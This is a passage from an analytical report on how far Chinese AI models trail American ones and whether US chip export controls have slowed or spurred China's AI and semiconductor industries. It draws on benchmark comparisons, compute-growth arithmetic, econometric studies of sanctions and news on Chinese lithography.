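Other evaluators give the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at 2.7% on a public leaderboard. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated 6% for June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

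These percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 percentage points on a maths competition where both got nearly everything right, and by 34 points on a private software test. A 3-point gap can therefore mean that two models are about equally good, or that the test was too easy to show the difference between them.

### Why the answers differ

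A model will score better on a public benchmark than on unfamiliar work if its developers tune it to the benchmark, either deliberately or by training on similar problems. V4 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public set of graduate science questions. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These gaps don't prove that the Chinese companies trained for the public tests, because PortBench tasks are also longer and Chinese models may be weaker at long tasks.

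The choice of tests matters just as much. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But as scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The ECI instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It puts K3 further back, partly because K3 did worse at research-level maths than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

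The gap on the hardest tasks can also be larger than the average gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models try to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

All these lags measure how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. The time China will need to reach today's American level can be longer. Claude Mythos Preview was released in April 2026, and in July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match its ECI score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. That projection now looks too long, at least for hacking, since K3.1 Pro has already matched the later Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks.

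Release dates also distort the comparison. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and American companies do more safety testing than Chinese ones before launching a model. Chinese laboratories may therefore trail American ones by a month or more longer than their released models do.

Most of the evaluators have an interest in the result. Moonshot and Z.ai want customers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, and it announced its 2025 tests of DeepSeek under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. UK AISI, which has no part in American export policy, found a gap only slightly smaller than CAISI's and says its methods probably underrate open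 models a little. A lag of four to eight months is therefore more credible than a lag of two months.

### A wider gap in November

By the autumn, measures of the gap between American and Chinese models differed. UK AISI reported on 8 December that the gap in hacking had "broadly held". EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) describes another index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American model. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the American lead grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The top Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, has 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 65.

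In January the lead was only 4 points, but that figure comes from an older version of the index. On 27 October Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, and gave 55% of the total to four complex agent tasks, so some of the increase since January comes from the new tests. The 12-point and 18-point leads were both measured with the new version, so the change in tests doesn't explain the growth between them. During those weeks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all improved their best models, and the top score rose by 7 points while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

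An 18-point lead can amount to a lag of only a few months. If the frontier gained 7 points every six weeks, it would gain 18 in about three and a half months, close to UK AISI's figure of four months. November was unusually busy, so the real lag is probably longer. But when the frontier advances faster, a lead can grow in points while staying the same in months.

### How a large compute gap becomes a lag of months

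Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, took roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. OpenAI used more, 2.1 × 10²⁵, for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. Qwen3-Max is still far more capable, because developers had meanwhile learned to get much more out of each operation. This gain is called algorithmic efficiency, and multiplying it by computing power gives effective compute.

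The frontier's effective compute grows by a large factor every year, so a country with much less of it may be only a short time behind:

lag in years = log₁₀(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's effective compute) ÷ powers of ten the frontier gains each year

If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold each year, a country with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is one year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind.

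Epoch AI's figures give a rough growth rate for training compute. The largest runs grew from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 to about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, or 0.59 powers of ten a year. Mertens and colleagues' estimate that shared techniques made training 7.5 times more efficient in about 2.4 years adds 0.36:

0.59 + 0.36 = 0.95 powers of ten a year

That is about a ninefold gain every year. Mertens and colleagues give a faster rate for models below the frontier, 50-fold in about two years, or 1.44 powers of ten a year. The table applies both rates to three measures of the compute gap, assuming Chinese and American developers are equally efficient. The third measure comes from a Center for Technology & Statecraft report that Huxiu cites.

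| Compute gap | Ratio | Powers of ten | Lag at 0.95 a year | Lag at 1.44 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US compute and all Chinese compute | 7 | 0.85 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Training runs of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 1.06 | 13 months | 9 months |
| OpenAI's compute and DeepSeek's, end of 2026 | 36 | 1.56 | 20 months | 13 months |

So even a 36-fold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of only one to two years. The measured lag is shorter, at four to eight months, and overlaps only with the lowest figure in the table. If effective compute grows by 0.95 powers of ten a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 3.6-fold gap. Chinese developers would then be making up a factor of two to ten through better techniques, learning from American models, or doing better on tests than in real use.

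The calculation is too rough to show which. If training compute grew only as fast as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, the sevenfold national gap would imply a lag of 18 months, leaving Chinese developers a lot to make up, while the fastest rate would leave them almost nothing. The formula also assumes that each country puts the same share of its compute into its best model. OpenAI uses about half of its chips to serve customers, and China divides a smaller total among many companies. CAISI wrote in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese developers were working at their country's frontier, and five different developers now hold the top five Chinese places on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of China's lag may come from dividing its chips among so many companies.

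The formula also explains why a shorter lag doesn't always mean that China is catching up. If the frontier speeds up and the compute ratio stays the same, the lag in months shrinks. Something like this happened in early 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open models, most of them Chinese, were on average only four months behind the best closed ones but still scored 8 ECI points lower. Google's lead over Moonshot was also 8 points in November 2025, when the usual Chinese lag was still seven months.

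### DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency

Critics of the controls often argue that they forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, and DeepSeek is their main example. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company's V3 and R1 models, which made it famous around the start of 2025, ran on Nvidia's H800. If DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, it did so before the October 2023 rule covered them, and V3 shows what a good team could do with chips from a period when the controls had a large gap, but provides little evidence about the effect of later rules.

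DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its engineers divided it into many small parts, called experts, and only a few of these work on any one token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time. The training text had 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard rule gives:

C = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same. If the model had used every parameter for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many operations. The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of slower 16-bit ones. Both techniques save compute on any chip, and American companies had the same reasons to use them.

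Another part of the work was a direct response to the controls, and engineers with H100s would have had much less reason to do it. To make up for the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and scheduled the work so that chips sent one batch of results while calculating the next.

Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models, running them cheaply and adapting them with little computing power. This is a correlation, and the controls may not have caused the shift, since cheaper AI was becoming attractive everywhere. Still, Chan told Congress that efficiency was much more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, "largely out of necessity".

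It is less clear that Chinese developers became more efficient than American ones. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the 142 of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using about an eighth of the training compute. In August 2025, OpenAI reached 140 with an open model that took only slightly more compute than R1. Days earlier, Alibaba had scored 145 with the same amount of compute as OpenAI's model. Chinese developers may therefore have had an edge, but these compute totals leave out failed experiments and whatever their models learned from American ones.

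DeepSeek has described its limited access to computing power as a problem rather than an advantage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In line with this, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's training compute rose by only about a quarter between V3 and V3.2, a year later. When Moonshot was able to build a larger model, it did so with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

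Prices are a poor guide to how good a company's engineers are, because they also reflect profit margins and the cost of hardware. Still, low prices once seemed to be the best evidence that Chinese models were efficient. In UK AISI's July tests, V4 Pro cost 28 cents for a hacking task that cost $12.50 with a comparable older Anthropic model. CAISI found a much smaller advantage over a small American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. By December the advantage had reversed in some cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08, Huxiu reports.

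The chip shortage probably led Chinese engineers to work harder on efficiency. But DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company can use them on many more chips. For efficiency to cancel out the controls, Chinese developers would have to keep finding improvements that their rivals couldn't copy.

### Learning from American models

A company can also save compute by training on a rival's answers, a practice known as distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Both methods let the company avoid much of the trial and error that the rival went through.

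Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns. According to Chan, Anthropic attributed some to Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, while the others described networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts don't think this is the only explanation for their progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and found in a joint November report that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models.

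Nobody has measured how much distillation helps. scaling01 looked for signs of it and found that Chinese laboratories began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could the ordinary advantage of followers, who can see which ideas have already worked. The calculation also used only the two Chinese companies that were improving fastest.

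A company that relies on copying can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to get ahead, which is roughly what Chinese developers have done since 2023. If distillation matters a lot, chip controls would have little effect on the lag for as long as the copying continued, and blocking the copying could lengthen the lag with no change in chip policy. American companies have started to make their models harder to copy, according to Huxiu.

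Developers also learn from what others publish openly, which chip controls don't restrict. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, so an improvement at Moonshot soon reaches Alibaba and Z.ai. Jin and colleagues found that the number of copies developers made of software projects for language models rose much more in China than in the United States around major American policy changes. American researchers use Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do.

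### What would show that the controls work

A steady seven-month lag could mean that the controls did nothing and Chinese developers would have trailed by seven months anyway. It could also mean that the controls stopped them from catching up. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, which no one can observe.

France offers a partial comparison because it has faced no similar restrictions on Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 its leading developer, Mistral, released a model that scored 135 on the ECI, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. Access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier. A company also needs money, skilled people and customers, and China may have had an advantage over France in all three.

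If a shortage of compute is holding China back, the gap in scores should widen, but only a year or more after a control takes effect, because developers can keep using the chips they already have. The gap should widen most on tasks that take a lot of compute, and more for China than for other trailing developers that can buy chips freely. Within China, companies with plenty of foreign chips should increasingly outperform those without. Huxiu's figures imply that ByteDance's main AI team has about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek, so its models should become clearly better than DeepSeek's if compute is decisive.

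Until the autumn of 2026, the evidence mostly suggested that the controls had not held back Chinese models. Kimi K3 came within about 5 ECI points of Anthropic's best public model, a smaller gap than Chinese models had the previous November. Compute also doesn't explain the ranking of Chinese developers very well, since the start-ups MiniMax and Moonshot rank above Alibaba, a far larger company.

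The gap has widened since October and is large on demanding work, which is what supporters of the controls would expect. When the new Artificial Analysis index came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a test of independent research and most open models scored under 10%. Huawei was also using up its stock of foreign memory in 2026. But at the same time, American companies were making distillation harder and had begun to use AI heavily in their own research. At Anthropic, the share of model-development tasks that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Using AI this way could make a compute advantage matter more, because a company with more chips can run more AI systems doing research. It could also widen the gap even if every control disappeared.

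The November rule on rented chips should be a better test, since it affects the largest source of Chinese compute and has a clear date. Companies that trained abroad, such as ByteDance, will lose more than those that rely on chips inside China. If their models lose ground to other Chinese models from late 2027, the controls are the most likely cause. If American models pull ahead of all Chinese models equally, faster research in the United States would explain it as well as the controls would.

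## Have the controls sped up China's own chip industry and research?

Chinese companies that can't buy American chips or chipmaking machines must do without them or find another supplier. Critics of the controls argue that this has given Chinese manufacturers the customers they used to lack, and that Washington is therefore helping to build the industry it wants to hold back. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, who warned that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up", and the analyst Dan Wang, who concluded that on balance the controls "have accelerated China's innovation drive".

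The argument that the controls have helped China's chip industry is that new suppliers improve when factories use their machines. A factory with a free choice buys the best machine, which is usually foreign. The Chinese toolmaker then earns nothing and never learns how its own machine performs after a year of constant production. Controls remove the foreign competitor, but they also take away the foreign parts, software and colleagues that Chinese engineers would have learned from. They speed up Chinese industry only if the benefit of less competition outweighs that loss.

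Supporters of the controls reply that China was already committed to building its own chip industry before they began. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, dates the effort to 2014, when Beijing set up its national chip fund. In 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan called for breakthroughs in chip design and packaging, and the five-year plan for 2021–2025 added chipmaking equipment and materials. FDD says American chip controls only began to take shape after 2019.

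These dates show that Beijing, though not necessarily Chinese customers, wanted a domestic chip industry long before the controls. Years after the fund began, Nvidia still dominated China's AI chip market because Chinese developers preferred its chips and could buy them. A drive that began in 2014 could also have sped up after 2022. Testing whether the controls sped it up requires comparing companies affected by a control with similar companies that weren't.

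### The 2007 rule on military uses

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for some civilian products if the American exporter knew, or should have known, that they were destined for military use in China. The final rule covered 59 customs categories of goods. BIS had first proposed 77 but dropped 18 after hearing objections, judging each by its military value, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold it.

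Liu and colleagues used the 18 dropped categories to estimate what would have happened without the rule. They followed Chinese firms from 2000 to 2013, comparing those that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported only dropped ones. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of the rule = change at affected firms − change at comparison firms

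If, for instance, patent applications had risen by 60% at the affected firms and 20% at the others, the rule's estimated effect would be 40 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, as their research and patenting did before 2007.

The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their total imports of these goods fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1% and those in other fields by 41.6%, so the firms were apparently redesigning their products as well as trying to replace the missing inputs. Private companies drove most of the response, which grew over time. It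 didn't fully protect the affected firms, whose sales fell by 3.4% relative to other firms.

The patent result is more robust than the research spending result. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after pairing each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and research record. Patenting still rose significantly, but research spending did not. To check whether the extra applications merely copied foreign inventions, they also looked at patents that examiners later granted, and these rose too.

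Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their patent applications on related technology by 361%, but from a very low starting point. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a rise from about 2 a year for every hundred suppliers to about 9. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group, that is roughly 90 extra applications a year.

The supplier figure could also make the response look more successful than it was, because the tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that learned to make a controlled product and won customers by 2014 counts as a supplier for the whole period, while one that tried and failed may not appear at all.

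### Companies on the Entity List

The other studies mostly concern the Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, and several of them find harm.

The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched Chinese firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with similar firms in the same sectors. The listed firms later filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when each patent is weighted by how often later patents cited it, a rough measure of quality.

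Lost collaboration with Americans explains most of the fall in patenting. American inventors contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants won through the main foreign and international channels between 2002 and 2012. After a listing, Chinese firms worked with fewer Americans, and the whole fall in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with them. Firms with no American co-inventors filed more patents than before, mainly because more of them filed at least one. Patenting also fell less at the most inventive firms in each industry than at the rest.

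The listings also affected unlisted Chinese firms. Those in the sanctioned technical fields, or in fields that build on them, filed fewer patents. But firms in the fields that the sanctioned ones draw on filed slightly more. As in the 2007 study, the gain appeared further up the supply chain.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at business results instead of research. Of 1,227 Chinese firms on the Entity List, 149 had published enough accounts to study. On average, being put on the list cut their revenue by 58%, their assets by 36% and their workforce by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms added before 2020.

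Albertson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why a control on what a company buys would reduce its sales so much. Its products may get worse without American parts, customers may start to see it as a risk, or it may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. They found no significant change in the firms' solvency, so the listings seem to have shrunk these companies without bankrupting them.

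Their results could understate or overstate the harm to listed firms. The sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it misses any that collapsed quickly. But a listed company can also move business to a new affiliate that isn't on the list. Its own accounts would then show a collapse in sales, even though some of those sales had moved to the affiliate. The researchers say they couldn't observe this.

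Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used data from 2015 to 2022 on companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They found no significant change in research spending after a company was added to the US Entity List, while total assets fell by about 6% and government subsidies rose by about 23%. Companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial for export licenses got more subsidies. Those whose suppliers had a chance of case-by-case approval built up inventories instead, probably in case the rules tightened.

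Their result helps to explain several studies that report more innovation. Anwar and co-authors and Shen and co-authors, both in 2024, found increases in patents or in "R&D intensity", which is research spending divided by total assets. Hu and co-authors, also in 2024, found higher intensity but little or no change in patents. Intensity can rise without any extra research. If assets fall by 6% and research spending stays the same:

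1 ÷ 0.94 = 1.064

The company now looks 6.4% more research-intensive, although it spends no more than before. Hayakawa and Yang are cautious about their figure for assets, which was no longer significant when they used a different method.

Huawei's research spending rose after BIS listed the company in 2019, but it had been growing faster before. The budget went from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, an increase of about 12% a year, compared with 19% a year between 2015 and 2018. Huawei may have spent more than it would have without the listing, since its sales suffered badly, but the increase alone doesn't show this.

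*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a Peking University draft that its authors call very preliminary, reports the most favourable results for China. In its data, listed companies, other importers of the same products and Chinese suppliers all raised their research spending and patenting. Share prices of the listed companies' Chinese suppliers also rose around the announcements, apparently because investors expected the suppliers to take over orders from American firms.

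| Study | Control | Research and patents | Business results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 products, from 2007 | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3%; suppliers' related patents up 361% | Sales down 3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, firms added 2013–2019 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality; slight rise in upstream fields | Not studied |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, accounts for 2012–2024 | Not studied | Revenue down 58%, assets down 36%, employment down 33% |
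| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, firms added 2018–2022 | No significant change in research spending | Assets down about 6%, subsidies up about 23% |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Research and patents up at listed firms, peers and suppliers | Suppliers' profits up |

### Why the studies disagree

A control on a product affects every Chinese buyer, so a Chinese company that makes a substitute can sell it to the whole market. An Entity List entry affects one company, whose unlisted rivals can still buy American parts and may take its customers. Some of the revenue behind the 58% fall could therefore have gone to other Chinese firms. That shift would appear as a loss in a comparison of listed and unlisted companies, even though China as a whole had lost nothing from it.

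The chip controls of October 2022 are closer to the 2007 rule than to the Entity List, because they cover products going to the entire country. The 2007 study is therefore the better guide to their effect on the industry, while the Entity List studies help more in understanding what happened to companies such as Huawei. Many of China's leading chip companies face both kinds of control.

The studies also count patents differently. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a lesser kind of patent that some countries don't grant, while Cao and colleagues excluded them and gave more weight to patents that others cited. Patent counts are an awkward measure of invention in China. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, but their inventiveness is unlikely to have grown as much. A patent also reveals how an invention works, so a company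 building a substitute for a sanctioned machine may prefer not to file one, and its patent count could fall even if it is still inventing.

Subsidies can also hide a listing's effect on research. If Beijing gives a listed company more money and its research spending stays level, the listing may have reduced the research the company would have funded itself. This hardly matters to an official in Washington, who can expect Beijing to respond and needs to plan for the combined effect. But it weakens the idea that hardship alone makes companies more inventive.

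Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because a study that stops early could miss the response to the controls altogether. Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies only to the year after their listing, whereas the patent response to the 2007 rule continued for at least six years. Albertson and colleagues found that the value of listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, recovered somewhat in the fourth and fifth years.

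The evidence on suppliers is more consistent. The 2007 study, the World Bank paper and the Peking University draft all find gains among suppliers to the companies that lost access, though their findings on those companies themselves differ. In the chip industry, these suppliers make machines, materials and memory. If the controls have backfired, the effect should be clearer at these suppliers than at Huawei.

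### From ordinary machinery to the technical limit

The 2007 rule mostly covered electrical equipment and other machinery, and affected firms could still import much of what they needed from elsewhere. But only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, so a firm that loses access to them can't import a slightly worse substitute to keep production going while its engineers catch up.

Cao and colleagues found that sanctions did less damage in sectors where Chinese firms were already close to American ones and relied more on Chinese knowledge. Lithography fits that description about as poorly as any part of the industry. The 2007 result is an average over many products, so a 41% rise is possible without any progress on the hardest one.

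Even a successful response could take a long time to produce a working factory. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019. ASML needed those 13 years even though it could buy parts from the best suppliers anywhere. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the technique works and being able to study finished machines. But patents could still rise for a decade before any factory used the resulting technology, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patenting after 2007 ever made Chinese firms more productive.

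### When China restricted rare earths

In 2010 China itself restricted exports, cutting its quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Innovation and exports then surged outside China in industries that use a lot of rare earths, according to Albertson and colleagues' summary of a study by Alfaro and co-authors (2025). Liu and colleagues add that the quotas encouraged new sources of supply.

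This supports the backfire argument with a case where the United States and its allies were the targets, so it doesn't depend on Chinese subsidies or the quality of Chinese patents. Rare earths are also more like chips than ordinary machinery is, because one country dominated the supply.

But the innovation didn't end buyers' dependence on China. Fifteen years later, China could still use export controls on rare earth magnets as leverage against the United States. Similarly, chip controls might increase Chinese research considerably while leaving the machines that are hardest to build out of China's reach.

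### Chinese lithography in late 2026

The most important recent progress is in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method that Chinese factories still rely on. Its advanced version, immersion DUV, shines light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. According to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna and reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory company CXMT are due to receive the first machines.

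These machines cannot yet replace ASML's. Reuters' source said they needed further testing and were far from matching the Dutch models. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* credits the technology to the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng and cites Chinese reports that compare the machines to a model ASML introduced in 2008. Production is also small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines with ASML's 130 a year. Even if Aishengna makes 20 in 2027, that would be about 15% of ASML's output.

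The announcement still came as a surprise. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The title comes from a forecast made a month earlier, in June, when the AI Futures Project expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. The new machines don't disprove the forecast, because it concerned large-scale chip production, not the first working machine. But it will have been badly wrong if SMIC runs 20 of the machines in volume production by 2028.

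An immersion DUV machine can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure. With repeated exposures, chipmakers can use it to make 7-nanometre-generation chips. Every extra exposure takes up machine time, so a factory without EUV needs more lithography machines for the same output. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* points out that a small Chinese fleet has little machine time to spare. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from selling or servicing immersion machines anywhere in China. If it passed, even a mediocre Chinese machine would become very valuable to SMIC.

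Progress on EUV is slower and harder to judge. According to a Reuters report summarised by TrendForce (2025), China completed a prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines and the work of former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had made no working chips. Beijing wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype resulted from a six-year government programme, and precise optics were a major obstacle, according to the Reuters text reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki.

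The six-year programme would have started in about 2019, the year BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. That timing fits the argument that the controls backfired better than the reply that China's chip push dates from 2014, although the programme could have started in 2019 for other reasons.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine. Light this weak has to shine on each wafer for longer, so a factory using it would make few chips. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the start-up claims 90% Chinese content but is three to five years from mass production.

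Another toolmaker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), similarly claims that over 90% of the key components in its newest lithography systems for making chips are Chinese and that the systems are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such percentages depend on how a company counts. A machine with 90% Chinese components still can't be finished without imports if the other 10% includes a lens that nobody in China can make.

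### Other machines, memory and the chips themselves

Chinese companies do much better with other chipmaking equipment. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks AMEC 13th in the world among makers of chip equipment and SMEE 20th. AMEC makes machines that etch the circuit pattern into the wafer, and factories reportedly use them to make 5-nanometre chips. Its founders had worked as engineers at the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, the kind of contact that the controls now restrict. AMEC already had a competitive product before October 2022, and the controls then pushed customers towards it. Controls are most likely to backfire where the target country already has a company this close to the frontier.

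The effect of timing is easier to test with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Chinese buyers could import it freely until December 2024. In September 2025 FDD listed it among the products that China still couldn't reliably make. Chinese production has begun to matter as Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs down, and Epoch AI estimates that about a sixth of the company's 2026 AI chips contain Chinese HBM. The control seems to have created demand for Chinese HBM, although it has also left Huawei short of memory.

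Catching up in memory chips may get harder for China. ASML's chief executive said in July that memory makers were replacing repeated DUV exposures with single EUV exposures to cut costs. The Chinese memory maker CXMT can't do the same until someone in China builds an EUV machine.

SMIC has gone further in making processors with DUV than many people expected. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes taking apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC made on its newest process, N+3. TechInsights concluded that the process works for phone chips but won't be viable for data-centre AI chips, because their larger size would mean low yields.

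Huawei is more optimistic. In May its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said that the company could advance significantly without EUV and would start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 with a technology it calls LogicFolding. TSMC plans to make the same generation in 2028. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts the current gap between the two companies at about five years, so these plans would narrow it to three. Huawei hasn't shown that it can make such chips in volume, and labels like "1.4-nanometre" no longer measure any particular part of a chip.

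The controls have probably sped up Chinese work on equipment and memory. Chinese factories had little reason to test a copy of a 2008 lithography machine while they could count on ASML for better machines and repairs. But the controls also deprive the industry of its best tools, and so far this seems to have hurt AI chips more than the faster domestic work has helped them. SMIC would make better processors today with ASML's EUV machines, and Huawei would sell more of them with Korean memory. The balance could change in the 2030s if Chinese machines become good enough to use in large numbers, because Washington and its allies would then have lost both the sales and the ability to slow China by withholding them.

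### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

Chinese companies buy Chinese chips partly because of pressure from Beijing, not only because of American controls. After Washington allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 in August 2025, Chinese official guidance and state media warned against relying on American chips, as FDD notes. Beijing has since rationed the much better H200.

Governments have long protected new industries by keeping out foreign competitors, usually with tariffs or quotas, to give domestic producers time to improve. Between 2022 and 2025, the United States provided most of this protection for China's AI chip industry by blocking sales of the best chips to China. When Washington eased its restrictions, Beijing began keeping foreign chips out itself.

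The protection matters most for software. Nvidia's customers write their programs with its CUDA tools, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and testing a lot of code. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the technology analyst Chen Jing argues that once developers have adapted their models to Chinese chips, Nvidia will lose much of the advantage that CUDA gives it. Developers would then have less reason to return to Nvidia even if every restriction ended.

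So far this is happening mainly in inference. In June a provincial unit of China Mobile and Huawei tested an inference system based on Huawei's chips on a live telecoms network. Chen says Chinese processors can already do many inference jobs, but training a flagship model is harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. He thinks the H20s and H200s already in China can sustain companies' current operations for six to twelve months. Global Times has reason to play down the effect of American controls, so his doubts about training are more credible than his confidence about inference.

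Both sides of the argument cite Beijing's purchasing policy as evidence. FDD argues that the policy shows China would never have accepted lasting dependence on American chips, so lifting the controls would gain the United States nothing. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, blames the policy on Washington's unreliability in applying the controls. "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses," he told Global Times.

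The order of events gives Huo some support. Beijing had wanted chip independence for years before the controls, yet it let Nvidia dominate the market. It began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips only after Washington had shown it could cut off the supply. But Beijing may have been waiting until Huawei could make AI chips in large numbers, because turning Nvidia away sooner would have left Chinese developers with almost nothing, and it might have acted then whatever Washington did.

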